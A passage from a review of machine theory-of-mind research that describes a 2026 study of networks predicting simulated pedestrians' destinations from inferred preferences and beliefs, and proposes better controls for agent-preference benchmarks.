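A single choice is also weak evidence of a preference. By the formula above, a viewer with no prior leaning should put the probability that the agent chooses the same object again at only 0.67, so an answer scored as wrong can still be reasonable. The test covers only models available by early 2026.

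### New agents on a familiar map

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to new agents without retraining. The agents are simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations, such as places to eat or study. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. A network receives 15 of the pedestrian's earlier walks and part of the current one. It uses these to estimate the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from both estimates and the current path.

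After training on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, the network predicted destinations about as well for new pedestrians as for familiar ones. Halfway through a walk, its prediction was correct for 36.1% of new pedestrians' walks and 36.3% of familiar pedestrians' walks, compared with about 4% for guessing. It also handled combinations of false beliefs that were not in its training data. However, all the walks take place on the same map, so the network may have learned which routes lead where on that map, and it would need retraining for another.

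Halfway through the walk, an inverse-planning program that was given the map and a description of how the pedestrians choose routes did about as well as the network, at 34.8%. With the complete walk, the program reached 93.1% and the network 55.6%, although the network's input then included the destination. Doering and colleagues attribute the network's lower score to its averaging over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last one.

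They also checked for the nearest-object shortcut that had misled the first networks on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. They selected walks that passed close to a place the pedestrian rarely visited and stopped each walk at the closest point. Overall, the network ranked the true destination above the nearby one more often than two simpler networks did, but the results varied with the pedestrians' beliefs.

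The network's estimates of preferences and beliefs are explicit, so the researchers could change them and see how its predictions changed. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with a strong preference for another kind of place raised the predicted probability of that kind by 34 percentage points on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered that destination's predicted probability by only about two points. This is a sounder test than shifting VideoMAE's representation along a probe's own weights, because it measures a later output that could have moved the wrong way.

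The edited predictions were still usually wrong. When the simulator gave a pedestrian the same new preferences or beliefs, the network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new destination in only 6% to 22% of cases.

The explicit estimates may not improve prediction either. In the main comparison, the network that had to predict through them usually did better than one with the same training signals but no such requirement. In a further check with five training runs of each, the network without the requirement did better, 25% to 20%. Both networks had learned from the simulator's record of what every pedestrian wanted and believed, information that isn't available to infants or in recordings of real people.

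### Controls that agent tests lack

Gandhi et al. and Shu et al. compare trained networks with chance or with people in their main results, but not with untrained networks. Some untrained networks scored far above 50% on GRASP, so a score of 60% or 65% on an agent test is hard to interpret without an untrained baseline.

Mirror-image episodes would be just as easy to add. Flipping a whole episode, including familiarisation, changes neither the agent's preference nor the shortest path, so the network's output should stay the same. Treger and Ullman used flipped layouts, but they retrained the networks first, so their results do not test this. A tester could also recolour the agent and the objects consistently throughout an episode.

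There is also no equivalent of scoring only where and when a violation is visible. Gandhi and colleagues show a few of the frames whose errors decided the score, but a systematic check would count how often the largest error occurs as the agent commits to one object, and how often it comes from something irrelevant, such as the first frame in which the agent moves.

Finally, testers could arrange preference episodes in sets of four, as IntPhys does for objects. The agent would choose the heart during familiarisation in two episodes and the cross in the other two. Each pair would have one test ending at the heart and one at the cross, with the objects in the same positions throughout. Going to the heart is expected after one history and unexpected after the other, so a network biased towards the nearer object, or one that predicts one ending more accurately, would get exactly one of the two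 pairs right in every set. The benchmark's balanced distances rule out the nearer-object shortcut only on average. A set of four would rule it out within each scene, along with any other bias towards one ending that does not depend on the agent's earlier choices.
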